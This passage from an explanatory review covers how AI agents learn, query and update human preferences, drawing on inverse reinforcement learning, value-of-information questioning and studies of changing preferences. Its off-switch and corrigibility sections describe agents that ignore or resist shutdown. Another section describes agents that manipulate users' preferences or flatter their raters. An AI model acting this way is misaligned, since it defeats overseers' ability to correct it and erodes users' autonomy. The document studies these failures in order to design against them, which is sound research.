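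This method fails if one careless answer rules out the traveller's true weight. A logit model, like the ones researchers fitted to hotel bookings, avoids this by treating each answer as evidence rather than proof, but it needs more answers. Each extra attribute also adds a weight to estimate.

The agent can also go wrong by assuming that the traveller uses a weighted sum. A traveller who wants the most scenic road under 85 minutes would choose the motorway in both comparisons. The agent would conclude that w is above 0.5 and take the motorway, even though the traveller wanted the valley road.

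### Past choices

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a person's actions and searches for a reward that would explain them. Route choice is the classic case. For *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) collected GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described each trip with 22 counts, such as the miles driven on interstates and the number of hard left turns.

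Their method starts with a guess at the weights, θ, and gives each possible route a probability:

probability of a route ∝ e^(θ · f),

where f is the list of counts for that route and θ · f is their weighted sum. This is the logit model applied to whole routes. The program then compares the counts it expects with the drivers' actual counts. If the drivers used interstates more than it expected, it raises the weight on interstate miles. It repeats this until the two sets of counts match.

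On trips held back for testing, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. The researchers also converted the weights to seconds to show how much extra time the taxi drivers would accept to avoid a particular kind of turn.

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) extended the method to a road network with about 200 million states, using trips that people made with navigation switched on. The learned rewards reproduced the driver's exact route on 49.6% of trips worldwide, compared with 42.8% for a hand-designed rule based on travel time and penalties. The paper reports improvements of 15.9% for cars and 24.1% for two-wheelers.

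The main weakness is that many sets of weights explain the same behaviour. A traveller who always takes the coast road could have any w below 0.5. Setting every weight to zero also fits any trip, because it makes all routes equally good. Ziebart and colleagues get a definite answer by choosing the probabilities that match the observed counts and otherwise favour no route. But that answer may be wrong for a new road. Travellers with a w of 0.2 and 0.45 could have identical past trips, yet only the first would take the imaginary 95-minute road over the motorway.

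Past choices also reflect the circumstances in which people made them. A taxi driver with a passenger has reasons to hurry that a family on holiday does not. Both systems also learned from groups. Ziebart and colleagues estimated the drivers' collective preferences, and the Google model learned separate preferences for each region. An agent could watch a single user instead, but it would have far fewer trips to learn from.

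### Conversation

People mostly give agents instructions in ordinary sentences. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system in which a language model writes several hypotheses about what the user wants and scores how well each fits the conversation so far. After each message, it updates the scores and can replace hypotheses that no longer fit.

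Conversation can convey reasons and exceptions that a list of weights leaves out. But the model's hypotheses may not include what the user wants, and words such as "value-conscious" can mean opposite things to the user and the agent. An agent can also mistake other information for a preference. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested a shopping agent that reviewed each question before asking it. The agent sometimes dropped a useful question because it mistook options listed on a product page for choices the shopper had already made.

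### A reward that only the person knows

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out two problems with learning only by observation. The first is that a robot that sees someone drink coffee every morning could learn to seek coffee for itself, when it should learn to fetch coffee for that person. The second is that efficient behaviour is often poor teaching. For example, someone who makes coffee as quickly as possible never shows the robot where the spare coffee is.

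Their alternative, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, treats the person and the robot as players in a game with a shared reward that only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward and updates them as it sees what the person does. Because the robot succeeds only when the person does, it has a reason to ask questions, and the person has a reason to teach.

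In one of their examples, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.52. A person who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. If the robot initially considered every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely, it learns only that θ is above 0.5, and its average estimate becomes 0.75. It therefore makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8, when 50 paperclips and 50 staples would have been worth 50. A person who wants to teach the robot makes one paperclip and one staple, worth 1.00. This is 0.04 less than two paperclips, but if the robot understands the signal, it makes 50 of each, which is worth 3.2 more than the 90 paperclips.

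Researchers long studied such games only in very simple settings. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled them up to the building game Minecraft, where an assistant helped a player build a house without knowing which of more than 10^400 possible designs the player wanted. With a simulated player, the assistant reduced the number of blocks the player had to place or break from 200 to 158, and the share of the house they completed rose from 71% to 80%. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant's help. The assistant could learn from a correction. After it built some walls too high and the player broke one extra block, it removed the rest.

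### What a question is worth

Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the traveller weights speed at 0.8 or at 0.3. Without asking, it expects an average score of 0.55 from the motorway, 0.45 from the coast road and 0.40 from the valley road, so it takes the motorway. If it asks and gets a truthful answer, it can take the motorway when the weight is 0.8, for a score of 0.8, and the coast road when the weight is 0.3, for a score of 0.7. Asking therefore raises the average score from 0.55 to 0.75, and the agent should ask if the interruption would take less than 0.20 off the score.

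The value of the question depends on how sure the agent already is:

| Chance that the weight is 0.8 | Choice without asking | Expected score without asking | Expected score with an answer | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Coast road | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| 50% | Motorway | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 80% | Motorway | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| 99% | Motorway | 0.795 | 0.799 | 0.004 |

Asking is less valuable when the answer is unreliable. If the traveller's answer is right only 80% of the time, the value of asking at even odds falls from 0.20 to 0.10.

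Uncertainty alone doesn't justify a question. If the two possible weights were 0.8 and 0.6, the agent would be just as unsure of the traveller's priorities, but it would choose the motorway either way, so the answer wouldn't help. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR, which asks only when it expects the answer to improve the result enough to outweigh the burden of asking, with versions that asked in order to reduce uncertainty. On ambiguous factual questions with GPT-5.4-mini, those versions were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

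When an agent should ask also depends on the stakes. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had an agent identify either an animal, for a reward of 1, or a patient's disease, for a reward of 10. Each question carried the same penalty in both tasks. In a medical example, the agent kept asking for several rounds after it would have stopped under a fixed confidence threshold.

An agent can sometimes do better by proposing an option and letting the person correct it than by asking first. Suppose that answering a question and correcting a proposed route each take 0.05 off the traveller's result. Asking first gives an expected 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70. If the agent proposes the motorway and waits, the traveller has to correct it only half the time, so the expected result is 0.75 − 0.025 = 0.725. This works only if the traveller notices the mistake and can still reverse it. When Nguyen-Hien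 and colleagues let users correct answers, REVOIR's total of questions and corrections was lower than the number of questions it had needed before, while the other methods needed more.

The calculation assumes that scores under different weights are comparable. It averages 0.8 for a traveller who cares mostly about speed with 0.7 for one who cares mostly about scenery, as if a point were worth the same to both. Mistakes can be measured in minutes instead. If the weight on speed is 0.8, taking the coast road by mistake is as bad as a delay of about 26 minutes. If the weight is 0.3, taking the motorway by mistake is as bad as a delay of about 47 minutes. At even odds, an agent that averages minutes would take the coast road without asking, and would value the question at about 13 minutes. Minutes aren't a neutral unit either, since a minute may matter more to someone in a hurry. The designer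 has to choose a unit, and that choice can change both the route and whether the agent asks.

### Deference and confident mistakes

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses similar reasoning to explain why a robot might let a person overrule it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to decide whether to switch it off.

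Suppose a purchasing agent thinks an order has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to the company and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Placing the order is worth 4 on average, and cancelling it is worth 0. If the agent waits for a manager who always judges correctly, the manager stops the bad orders and the average rises to 7, a gain of 3 over placing the order without waiting. The researchers prove that if the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better when the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

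The advantage of waiting shrinks as the agent grows more confident. If the agent is 99% sure that the order is good, placing it is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9. But if the manager is wrong 5% of the time, waiting is worth only 9.4, so the agent places the order without asking. At 70% confidence, it would still wait for the same manager, because waiting would be worth 6.5.

An agent is sometimes right to ignore a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. Critics object that an agent that keeps learning will eventually have almost no reason to defer to anyone. It might even resist being switched off before then, because it expects that watching people will teach it whatever it still needs to know. Failing to defer does little harm if the agent has learned the person's priorities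 correctly, but it is dangerous if the agent is confidently wrong.

Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the traveller weights speed at 0.8, but the true weight is 0.3. The agent calculates that a question is worth 0.004, so it doesn't ask, and the traveller loses 0.4 by taking the motorway. The traveller then objects and asks for scenery. If the agent assumes that such objections are right 80% of the time, each one cuts the odds in favour of speed to a quarter. The odds start at 99 to 1 and fall to about 25 to 1, 6 to 1 and 1.5 to 1 after the first three objections, so the agent changes route only after the fourth. If it had given the traveller's true weight a probability of zero, no number of objections would change its route.

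Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that a programming error can have the same effect. He imagined a robot that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1. If θ is 1, the risky action is worth −50, but a robot mistakenly programmed with a plus sign instead of the minus values it at 54 and takes it whatever the person says. Adding an off switch that the robot is free to ignore doesn't help, because the robot calculates that stopping would forfeit a large reward. Nor does knowing θ exactly, because the error is in how the robot uses it.

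Carey concluded that a shutdown command should depend on one small, verified piece of code rather than on the robot having a correct model of what people value. Even this fails in some of his examples, because the robot avoids the situation in which the switch works. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes separate safety rewards that rank lexicographically above the task reward, so no gain on the task can outweigh them. The agent then has a reason to defer even when it is certain, but designers must still define those rewards correctly.

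### How well language-model agents ask

Language-model agents often fail to ask when they should. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites one test in which ten language models all tended to ask too little, especially later in a conversation, and another in which agents made up missing details instead of asking for them. Training may be partly responsible. Laidlaw and colleagues note that developers commonly train models to produce single answers that people rate highly, which discourages questions.

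More reasoning doesn't solve the problem. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort above a low setting, the model asked very few questions and its accuracy did not improve consistently. Simple instructions don't reliably help either. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

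Agents that do ask questions tend to stop too early. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) studied agents that turn ordinary requests into database queries. It found that making them ask more questions improved their results considerably, but the extra questions became less useful. When agents had to ask ten questions, an average of 4.8 addressed a real ambiguity, 2.9 were not critical, and 1.8 were ones the user could not answer.

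Zhang and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, testing eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, on shopping and on customer service for a retailer, an airline and a telecoms company. Simulated users began with a general request and gave details only when asked. With no limit on questions, the agents asked an average of 2.84 per session, not counting required steps such as identity checks. This raised the average task score to 49.4 out of 100, about 14 points higher than when they never asked.

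The researchers then capped the number of questions. They also measured the cost to the user's attention, charging one unit for each question and up to two more if it was hard to read or not worth asking:

| Maximum questions | Reduction in attention cost | Share of total score kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

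One question therefore gave about half the benefit of unlimited asking. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a cap on questions suits users who would give up more than about two points of task score to avoid one unit of attention cost. Just telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced attention cost by only 16%.

Some models ask much better questions than others. On the telecoms tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Training can also improve an agent's questions. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to ask relevant, answerable questions about software tasks matched GPT-5's performance while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

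In shopping, missed questions were a bigger problem than unnecessary ones. Simulated shoppers each withheld an average of 7.1 requirements, such as a size or a price limit. Even agents with no cap on questions discovered only 31.1% of these, so a cap can't fix the problem. An agent that needs seven facts would do better to look some up in past orders, or to ask one clear question that covers several.

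Calculating the value of a question has had mixed results. On household tasks such as making an omelette for someone with unstated preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users. A rival trained for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored about six points higher than an agent that always asked.

Dong and colleagues tested their method on several tasks, including flight booking. There, the agent saw five of a user's past choices, could ask questions, and then predicted which of three new flights the user would prefer. Across all tasks, the method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But in a guessing game where each question lowered the score by 0.20, it averaged −0.96, while an agent that never asked would have scored zero.

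Zhang and colleagues adapted this method for customer service, and it did worse than a simple cap on questions. With the same limit, it chose less valuable questions, and it earned 4.6 fewer points when both approaches demanded equal attention. The formula is sound, but the agent has to estimate every number in it, including how likely each preference is and how much an answer would help, and poor estimates can lead it to ask the wrong questions. Dong and colleagues found that their models' probabilities were less accurate for medical diagnosis than for guessing animals.

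None of these experiments shows how many questions real users will tolerate. The closest evidence comes from two professional annotators who compared 120 pairs of conversations for Zhang and colleagues. When one conversation contained more questions, they judged its questions more burdensome 90.8% of the time, but the whole conversation more tiring only 62.5% of the time. When the number of questions was equal, whether they were worth asking mattered most, and their length made little difference. However, the annotators did not have to answer the questions themselves. The simulated users in these tests also always had a preference to report, which real people sometimes don't.

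### Robots that adapt to a person

The University of Michigan's *Building trust between humans and robots when managing conflicting objectives* tested with real people whether adapting to someone's priorities helps. Each participant played a game as a soldier searching buildings, trying to finish quickly and stay healthy. Before each building, a flying robot assessed the danger and recommended whether to send in a shield robot, which protected the soldier but took extra time. The participant accepted or rejected the advice and then rated how much they trusted it.

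The researchers compared three versions of the robot. The first assumed that the participant shared its programmed priorities. The second learned the participant's priorities and used them to predict trust and behaviour, but still based its recommendations on its own priorities. The third learned the participant's priorities and adopted them.

When the robot began with no information about the participants, they trusted it and relied on it more if it adopted their priorities. They also reported a lower workload and felt that the team performed better. When the robot began with good information about people's priorities, adapting brought no such benefits because it had little left to learn. Asking a question is likewise less useful when the agent's initial estimate is better. The robot's algorithm assumed that a participant's priorities stayed the same throughout the mission, although a soldier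 who is running out of time might reasonably start to take more risks.

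## Preferences that change with context, over time or through the agent

People's priorities vary with context and change over time, but most methods for learning them assume a single, fixed set. A traveller may want speed on a commute and scenery on a holiday. Someone may form a view on a trade-off only when an agent asks about it. Priorities shift over the years, for instance when people have children or retire. An agent can also change what its user wants through the options it shows and the habits it encourages. An agent that confuses these cases will make mistakes, such as choosing the scenic route for a commute because the traveller preferred it on holiday.

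### Twenty commutes and a holiday

Suppose an agent has watched its user make twenty commutes and has learned to weight speed at 0.9. On the first day of a holiday, the user's weight on speed is only 0.2. The agent, still using 0.9, scores the motorway at 0.90, the valley road at 0.42 and the coast road at 0.10, so it takes the motorway. The user's holiday weights would score the motorway at 0.20 and the coast road at 0.80. The agent assumes the user would accept a delay of about half a minute for a point of scenery, but on holiday the user would accept 17.5 minutes.

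Observing more commutes would only make the agent more confident in its mistake. Averaging across commutes and holiday trips doesn't help either. If the user made equal numbers of each, the average weight would be 0.55 and the agent would take the motorway every time.

A better answer is to keep separate weights for each context. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes systems that learn a separate model for each value, such as time or comfort, and combine them with weights that depend on the situation. The user can change the weights by selecting a mode.

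This works only if someone notices that the context has changed. With weights of 0.9 for commutes and 0.2 for holidays, the agent should take the coast road only if the chance of a holiday is above 57%. After twenty commutes in a row, a simple statistical rule puts that chance at 1 in 22. Taking the motorway on a holiday loses 0.6, so asking the user first is worth only about 0.03. If answering takes 0.05 off the result, as in the earlier example, the agent doesn't ask and takes the motorway even when the trip is a holiday. A clue such as a hotel booking or a Saturday departure could prevent the mistake. If it raised the chance of a holiday to 50%, asking would be worth 0.30 and the agent would ask.

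Agents can lose the context of a preference when they store it. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents given no memories, neutral memories or memories that could bias their use of software tools. The biasing memories distorted the actions of every model. Memory systems frequently dropped the personal context and kept the preference as a general instruction, so "Take the fastest road to work" could become "prefers fast roads".

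*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* warns that when an agent's weights depend on context, the agent may gain by manipulating that context. In the route example, the best route scores 0.9 on a commute but 0.8 on a holiday, so an agent that maximised its total score would score higher if its user stayed in commuting mode.

### Preferences that depend on the question

Even in a familiar context, a user may have no settled preference for the agent to find. The best-known evidence comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They offered students pairs of bets, one safe and one a long shot, with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average of $3.95. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an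 average of $3.94.

In the first experiment, 173 students chose between a safe bet and a long shot in each pair, without any real gambling. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would accept for each. Someone with a stored value for each bet would put the higher price on the bet they had chosen. But 127 students (73%) put the higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet.

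Carelessness does not explain these reversals. The researchers calculated that random slips would have produced the expected reversal and its opposite about equally often, but 43% of responses showed the expected reversal and only 3% showed the opposite. The students were not indifferent either, since they reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them.

Fourteen other students then played for winnings, after careful instructions and repeated chances to reconsider. Six reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet, and five did so sometimes. The researchers interviewed 11 of the 14 and tried to talk them out of it, if necessary by showing them how they could lose money. Suppose a student prices the long shot at $7.50 and the safe bet at $3.90, but would rather play the safe bet. A trader could sell the student the long shot for $7.50, take it back in exchange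 for the safe bet, buy the safe bet back for $3.90 and keep $3.60, then start again. Six students changed their answers after a little persuasion, three changed them only after seeing this trick, and two refused to change.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, often by too little. People who choose between two bets can compare them feature by feature. An experiment with 49 pairs of bets supported this. When the long shot's prize was larger relative to the safe bet's, more students priced the long shot above the safe bet, but no more of them chose it. The possible losses affected their choices but not their prices. The weight students gave each attribute therefore depended on whether they were pricing the bets or choosing between them.

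The effect also occurs outside student samples. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found it among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, including for bets that lose money on average. Economists have reproduced it many times since, even when people could see another bet while setting a price. Some related findings have been harder to reproduce. When researchers repeated experiments on whether people weigh options differently when choosing than when rejecting, they found no consistent effect among 1,026 participants.

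An agent therefore can't assume that asking users what they would pay will reveal the same weights as asking them to choose. A user who says they would pay $40 extra for a cleaner flight may still pick the cheaper one when the two appear side by side. The agent could ask both questions and point out any contradiction, though that takes more of the user's attention. Lichtenstein and Slovic deliberately matched the average payoffs of their bets, so the problem is probably smaller when one option suits the user much better.

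Forming a preference on the spot is not necessarily an error. Wang notes that people can often do so through deliberation, without learning new facts. Choosing can also change preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their initial preference was weak. A traveller with no preference about scenery might take the coast road at an agent's suggestion, come to like it, and then appear to have wanted it all along.

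### Telling lasting change from noise

When a user's answers change, the agent has to judge whether the change will last. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied this with decisions about who should receive a donated kidney. In each session, participants compared 60 pairs of imaginary patients, described by eight features such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Six comparisons came up twice in every session, with the features and patients in a new order. The 404 people in the analysis each completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

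On average, people changed their answer to the same comparison 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They did so more often when the comparison involved more trade-offs. Some people seemed to simplify their reasoning over time and rely on fewer features, while others varied without a clear pattern. Simple AI models made more errors when predicting the answers of people whose answers were unstable, and those errors increased over time.

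Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow a considered change of mind but ignore a slip caused by tiredness. A record of choices may not show which happened. Someone who starts using fewer features might have decided what matters most, or might be bored with the survey.

An agent that forgets old evidence faster will adapt sooner but also make more mistakes of this kind. Suppose each trip reveals the user's weight on speed, and the weight falls permanently from 0.8 to 0.3 after 200 trips because the user retires. An agent that averages all the trips will keep taking the motorway for about 300 more. If it averages only the last 20, it will switch to the coast road after 13. If it averages only the last five, it will switch after four, but it could also switch after four holiday trips by a user who still has a job.

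The agent might not see the evidence at all. If it chooses every route itself, its records will keep showing motorway trips, and it will learn of the change only if the user objects.

### Whether assistants update their memories

Assistants built on language models often store preferences as text instead of numerical weights. An old preference can remain stored alongside the one that replaced it, and the assistant must work out which still applies. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025) tests long-term memory, checking separately whether a model gives the latest value when a fact has changed and whether it follows a user's stated preferences. *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2025) compared each of five existing memory methods with and without an added component for revising preferences.

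*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether an assistant follows a user's newer preference when its memory also holds an outdated one. A judge checks the assistant's answer. This is a fair test when the user has clearly changed their mind. But always following the latest preference would fail the commuter who has just come back from holiday, because that preference may have been meant only for the holiday.

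*CAPTURE* (2026) draws these distinctions more carefully. It uses histories of 480 users, in which a preference may change at once, shift gradually over three to five events, or switch back and forth between two earlier states. In others, two preferences both hold at once but in different areas of life, so the assistant should keep both. The assistant isn't told which pattern it faces or when the change occurred. The benchmark also covers memory poisoning, in which false information enters an assistant's memory and can look like a genuine change of mind. A companion study followed 40 people for two to three weeks.

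The available results suggest that current systems often struggle with changing preferences. *AlpsBench* (2026), which uses real conversations between people and language models, lists preference drift among the main difficulties for the models it tested. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) compares two kinds of agent memory using one user's changing dietary preferences. One kept an updated summary, while the other retrieved the old records most similar to the current request. Over 20 tasks, the agent with the summary earned 0.18 more reward.

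The retrieval system could not give outdated records less priority. It also missed preferences that still applied but did not resemble the request. Most of the gap came from information that was in memory but not retrieved. This is a detailed study of a single user, so it illustrates the failure but does not show how common it is. Summaries can drop the context that made a preference valid.

### When the agent changes what the user wants

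Better memory doesn't solve the problem if the agent causes the change in preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine that Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. She then changes her mind and asks for fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might find it easier to soothe her worries about her health than to improve her diet. She would then be content with a life that her earlier self would have found horrifying.

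Their formal model extends the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. The standard version has states of the world (s), actions (a), probabilities of moving between states, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues add θ, the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how they judge an outcome. An action can change both the world and the person, with probability

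T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

where s′ and θ′ are the new states. The reward function R also depends on θ, so the same event can be good according to one θ and bad according to another. If no plan is best according to every θ the person could reach, the problem is "normatively ambiguous".

In their simplest example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates exposure at −100, but the first exposure turns him into a believer who rates each further one at 100. A system that adds up the ratings he gives at the time of each exposure gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 from three exposures. Converting him therefore gives a positive total by the third exposure, although he didn't want it at the start.

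The route score can create the same incentive. A traveller who weights speed at 0.6 can get a score of at most 0.6, from the motorway, while one who weights it at 0.95 can get 0.95. Because balanced tastes are harder to satisfy, an agent that maximises this score over a year would gain from making its user care about almost nothing but speed, perhaps by reporting the minutes lost after every scenic drive.

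Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining what the agent should maximise:

| Objective | Preferences used to judge each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's preferences at that step | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's preferences at the end | Permits any influence the person ends up approving |
| Initial reward | The person's preferences at the start | Can lock in old preferences and still reward influence |
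| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the agent | Gives up on helping the person's preferences improve, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at that step, if the agent leaves their natural development unchanged | May allow the agent to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those at that step, ignoring later steps | Can still reward influence and makes the agent less capable |
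| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Requires a contested judgement and can still reward influence |
| ParetoUD | All the preferences the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Final reward resembles a common way of training language models, in which people compare finished answers. This training can reward a model for flattering its judges or hiding information from them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this helps explain sycophancy, models' tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

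A system that serves a person's initial preferences can still have a reason to influence them. If Bob already believes conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him believing them and pull him back if he has doubts. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he then rates every step at −10.

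Changing how far ahead the agent plans doesn't reliably help either. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of cases with two possible sets of preferences, an agent that maximises real-time reward will have an incentive to influence the person if it plans far enough ahead and the new preferences allow a higher average reward. But an agent that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait because it gets attention now, even though it reduces trust later. Planning further ahead lets the agent take that loss of trust into account.

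The researchers propose ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". It allows a plan only if the plan scores at least as high as having the agent do nothing under every reachable θ. It then chooses a Pareto-optimal plan from those that remain. For a traveller who usually takes the farm lane, the agent can recommend the valley road, which is faster and more scenic. For one who usually takes the motorway, it cannot recommend either of the other roads, because a version of the traveller who cared only about speed would lose time. This requirement prevents the agent from making most of the trade-offs that people want to delegate.

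The mathematics can't determine which kinds of influence are acceptable. The same numbers can describe Bob's conversion and a student who hates a difficult course at first but later values it. Carroll and colleagues note that retelling an example in this way can reverse people's judgement of it. Their examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in real products. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people help friends whose preferences change, even without a complete theory of how to do it.

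In later work on acceptable influence, Kanwal and Tran propose that designers should govern how preferences develop, instead of only satisfying current ones. The changes should be coherent, rest on sound beliefs, avoid manipulation, leave people better able to act under uncertainty, and win their approval on reflection. But approval on reflection is hard to use as a test, since the converted Bob might sincerely approve of his conversion.

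*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the question from one user to a population. It criticises personalised assistants for aligning with the preferences they currently infer, and studies how the strength of alignment interacts with social connections, differences between people and a changing environment.

### Which self the agent should serve

Philosophers have studied a similar problem, in which a person's choice will affect a future self with different values. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that the person maximise a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. Suppose a commuter is choosing between a house by the motorway and one by the coast road. They weight speed at 0.9 now but expect to weight it at 0.2 after retiring. If each house has the same scores as its road, the coast house is the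 better choice only when the retired self gets more than 57% of the total weight.

This is the same calculation as the one for detecting a holiday, but the 57% means something different. Travel records and hotel bookings are evidence about whether today is a holiday, but not about how much a future self should count. An agent that uses Pettigrew's average therefore still needs someone to decide that weight.

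In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul doubts whether people can know the utilities to put into the average. Someone who has never had a child can't fully know what being a parent will be like for them, and the experience may also change what they care about. Surveys of other parents can't fully supply that knowledge. Paul suggests that people can decide partly on whether they want to discover who they would become. An agent could help by gathering facts about childcare or money, but its predictions of later satisfaction wouldn't settle whether its user wants to find out.

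*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also objects that treating someone as a collection of selves at different times can overlook the practical unity that makes them one person. People make plans and keep promises over time, and a weighted average doesn't easily explain why an earlier promise should matter to a later self who no longer feels like keeping it.

Schrage (2026), in *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?*, describes a chief financial officer who clears 17 recommendations from agents after midnight, before an earnings call. The officer's "strategic self" had set the priorities for the quarter, but an exhausted self approves the decisions. Schrage argues that an agent sides with whichever self is giving the instructions, unless someone designs it otherwise.

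His remedy is a charter, a standing instruction that covers what the agent should do when a new request conflicts with an earlier commitment. In one example, the officer has told an agent to flag any supplier renewal that costs over 5% more. At 11 p.m., the officer tells it to push one through anyway. The agent records the conflict and shows it to the officer before obeying or refusing. If the decision is important, the officer must then say whether an assumption, a criterion for success, a constraint or a trade-off has changed.

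Some evidence supports giving weight to plans that people make in advance. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that people often plan to wait for a larger reward, then choose a smaller immediate one when the moment arrives. But the officer's decision at midnight is not always wrong, since the supplier might have just revealed a shortage that the officer didn't know about in the morning. Schrage's charter allows for this by letting users reverse earlier decisions as long as they do so deliberately. He warns that an agent aligned with a snapshot of someone's preferences could stop them from becoming a different person.

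Schrage's paper is theoretical and includes no experiment showing that charters lead to better decisions. He accepts that constantly asking which self is in charge could crowd out spontaneous action, and he would keep the method for consequential choices.

### Norms for a good assistant

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and their co-authors argue that an AI system should aim to follow norms suited to its role, and use preferences as information about how to fill that role well. For a narrow tool such as a route planner, matching the user's preferences may be enough, because people usually know how to weigh time against comfort on a particular trip. A general assistant that works with someone for years needs broader standards.

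The paper distinguishes between preferences that change because someone learns something and those that change because their fundamental values do. If a traveller stops choosing the coast road after finding out it makes them carsick, an assistant can aim for what the traveller would want with better information. But if someone comes to value quiet over adventure as they grow older, neither set of values is necessarily better informed, so the assistant couldn't work out which to follow just by gathering more facts.

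A good assistant, on this account, remains uncertain about what its user wants and avoids carrying preferences from one context into another without good reason. It respects the user's deeper values, which can sometimes take priority over an immediate request. It lets those values develop without manipulating them, and considers other people's interests. In the holiday example, it would be wary of relying on the twenty commutes. Before ordering Alice's meal, it might remind her of her earlier instruction and ask what had changed.

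Developers already have some ways to train for such norms. The paper points out that people who rate a language model's answers usually judge whether the answers are helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than saying what they personally want. Developers could also ask them to judge whether an assistant handled a change of mind well.

The weakness of this approach is that words such as "manipulate" and "respect" leave much of the dispute open. One person might see a reminder about healthy eating as loyal help, and another as nagging. The paper says society will have to decide on the standards collectively. Carroll and colleagues warn that companies' economic incentives often conflict with their users' well-being, so a shopping company might not choose the same standards as its customers.

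## Choices for which no set of weights is correct

Asking good questions and noticing changes of mind can help an agent only if its user has priorities to learn, and in some choices the user may have none that settle the matter. The philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying home to care for his elderly mother. Wang points out that the student could know exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how miserable his mother would be without him, and still find neither option better.

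Philosophers use the small improvement test to check whether two options are equally good. If they are, any improvement to one makes it the better option. Suppose the student hears that he would be slightly more useful to the Free French than he had thought. Joining is now a little better than it was, but he would probably be as torn as before. If so, the options were not equal.

The philosopher Ruth Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, sets out the argument in steps, using a diner who has tasted two desserts:

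- The apple pie tastes neither better nor worse than the lemon sorbet.
- The pie tastes better with whipped cream than without.
- The pie with cream still doesn't taste better than the sorbet.
- So the plain pie and the sorbet are not equally tasty. If they were, the pie with cream would beat the sorbet too.

All the steps must concern the same thing, which here is taste. Giving the diner ten dollars with the pie would prove nothing, because money doesn't make the pie taste better.

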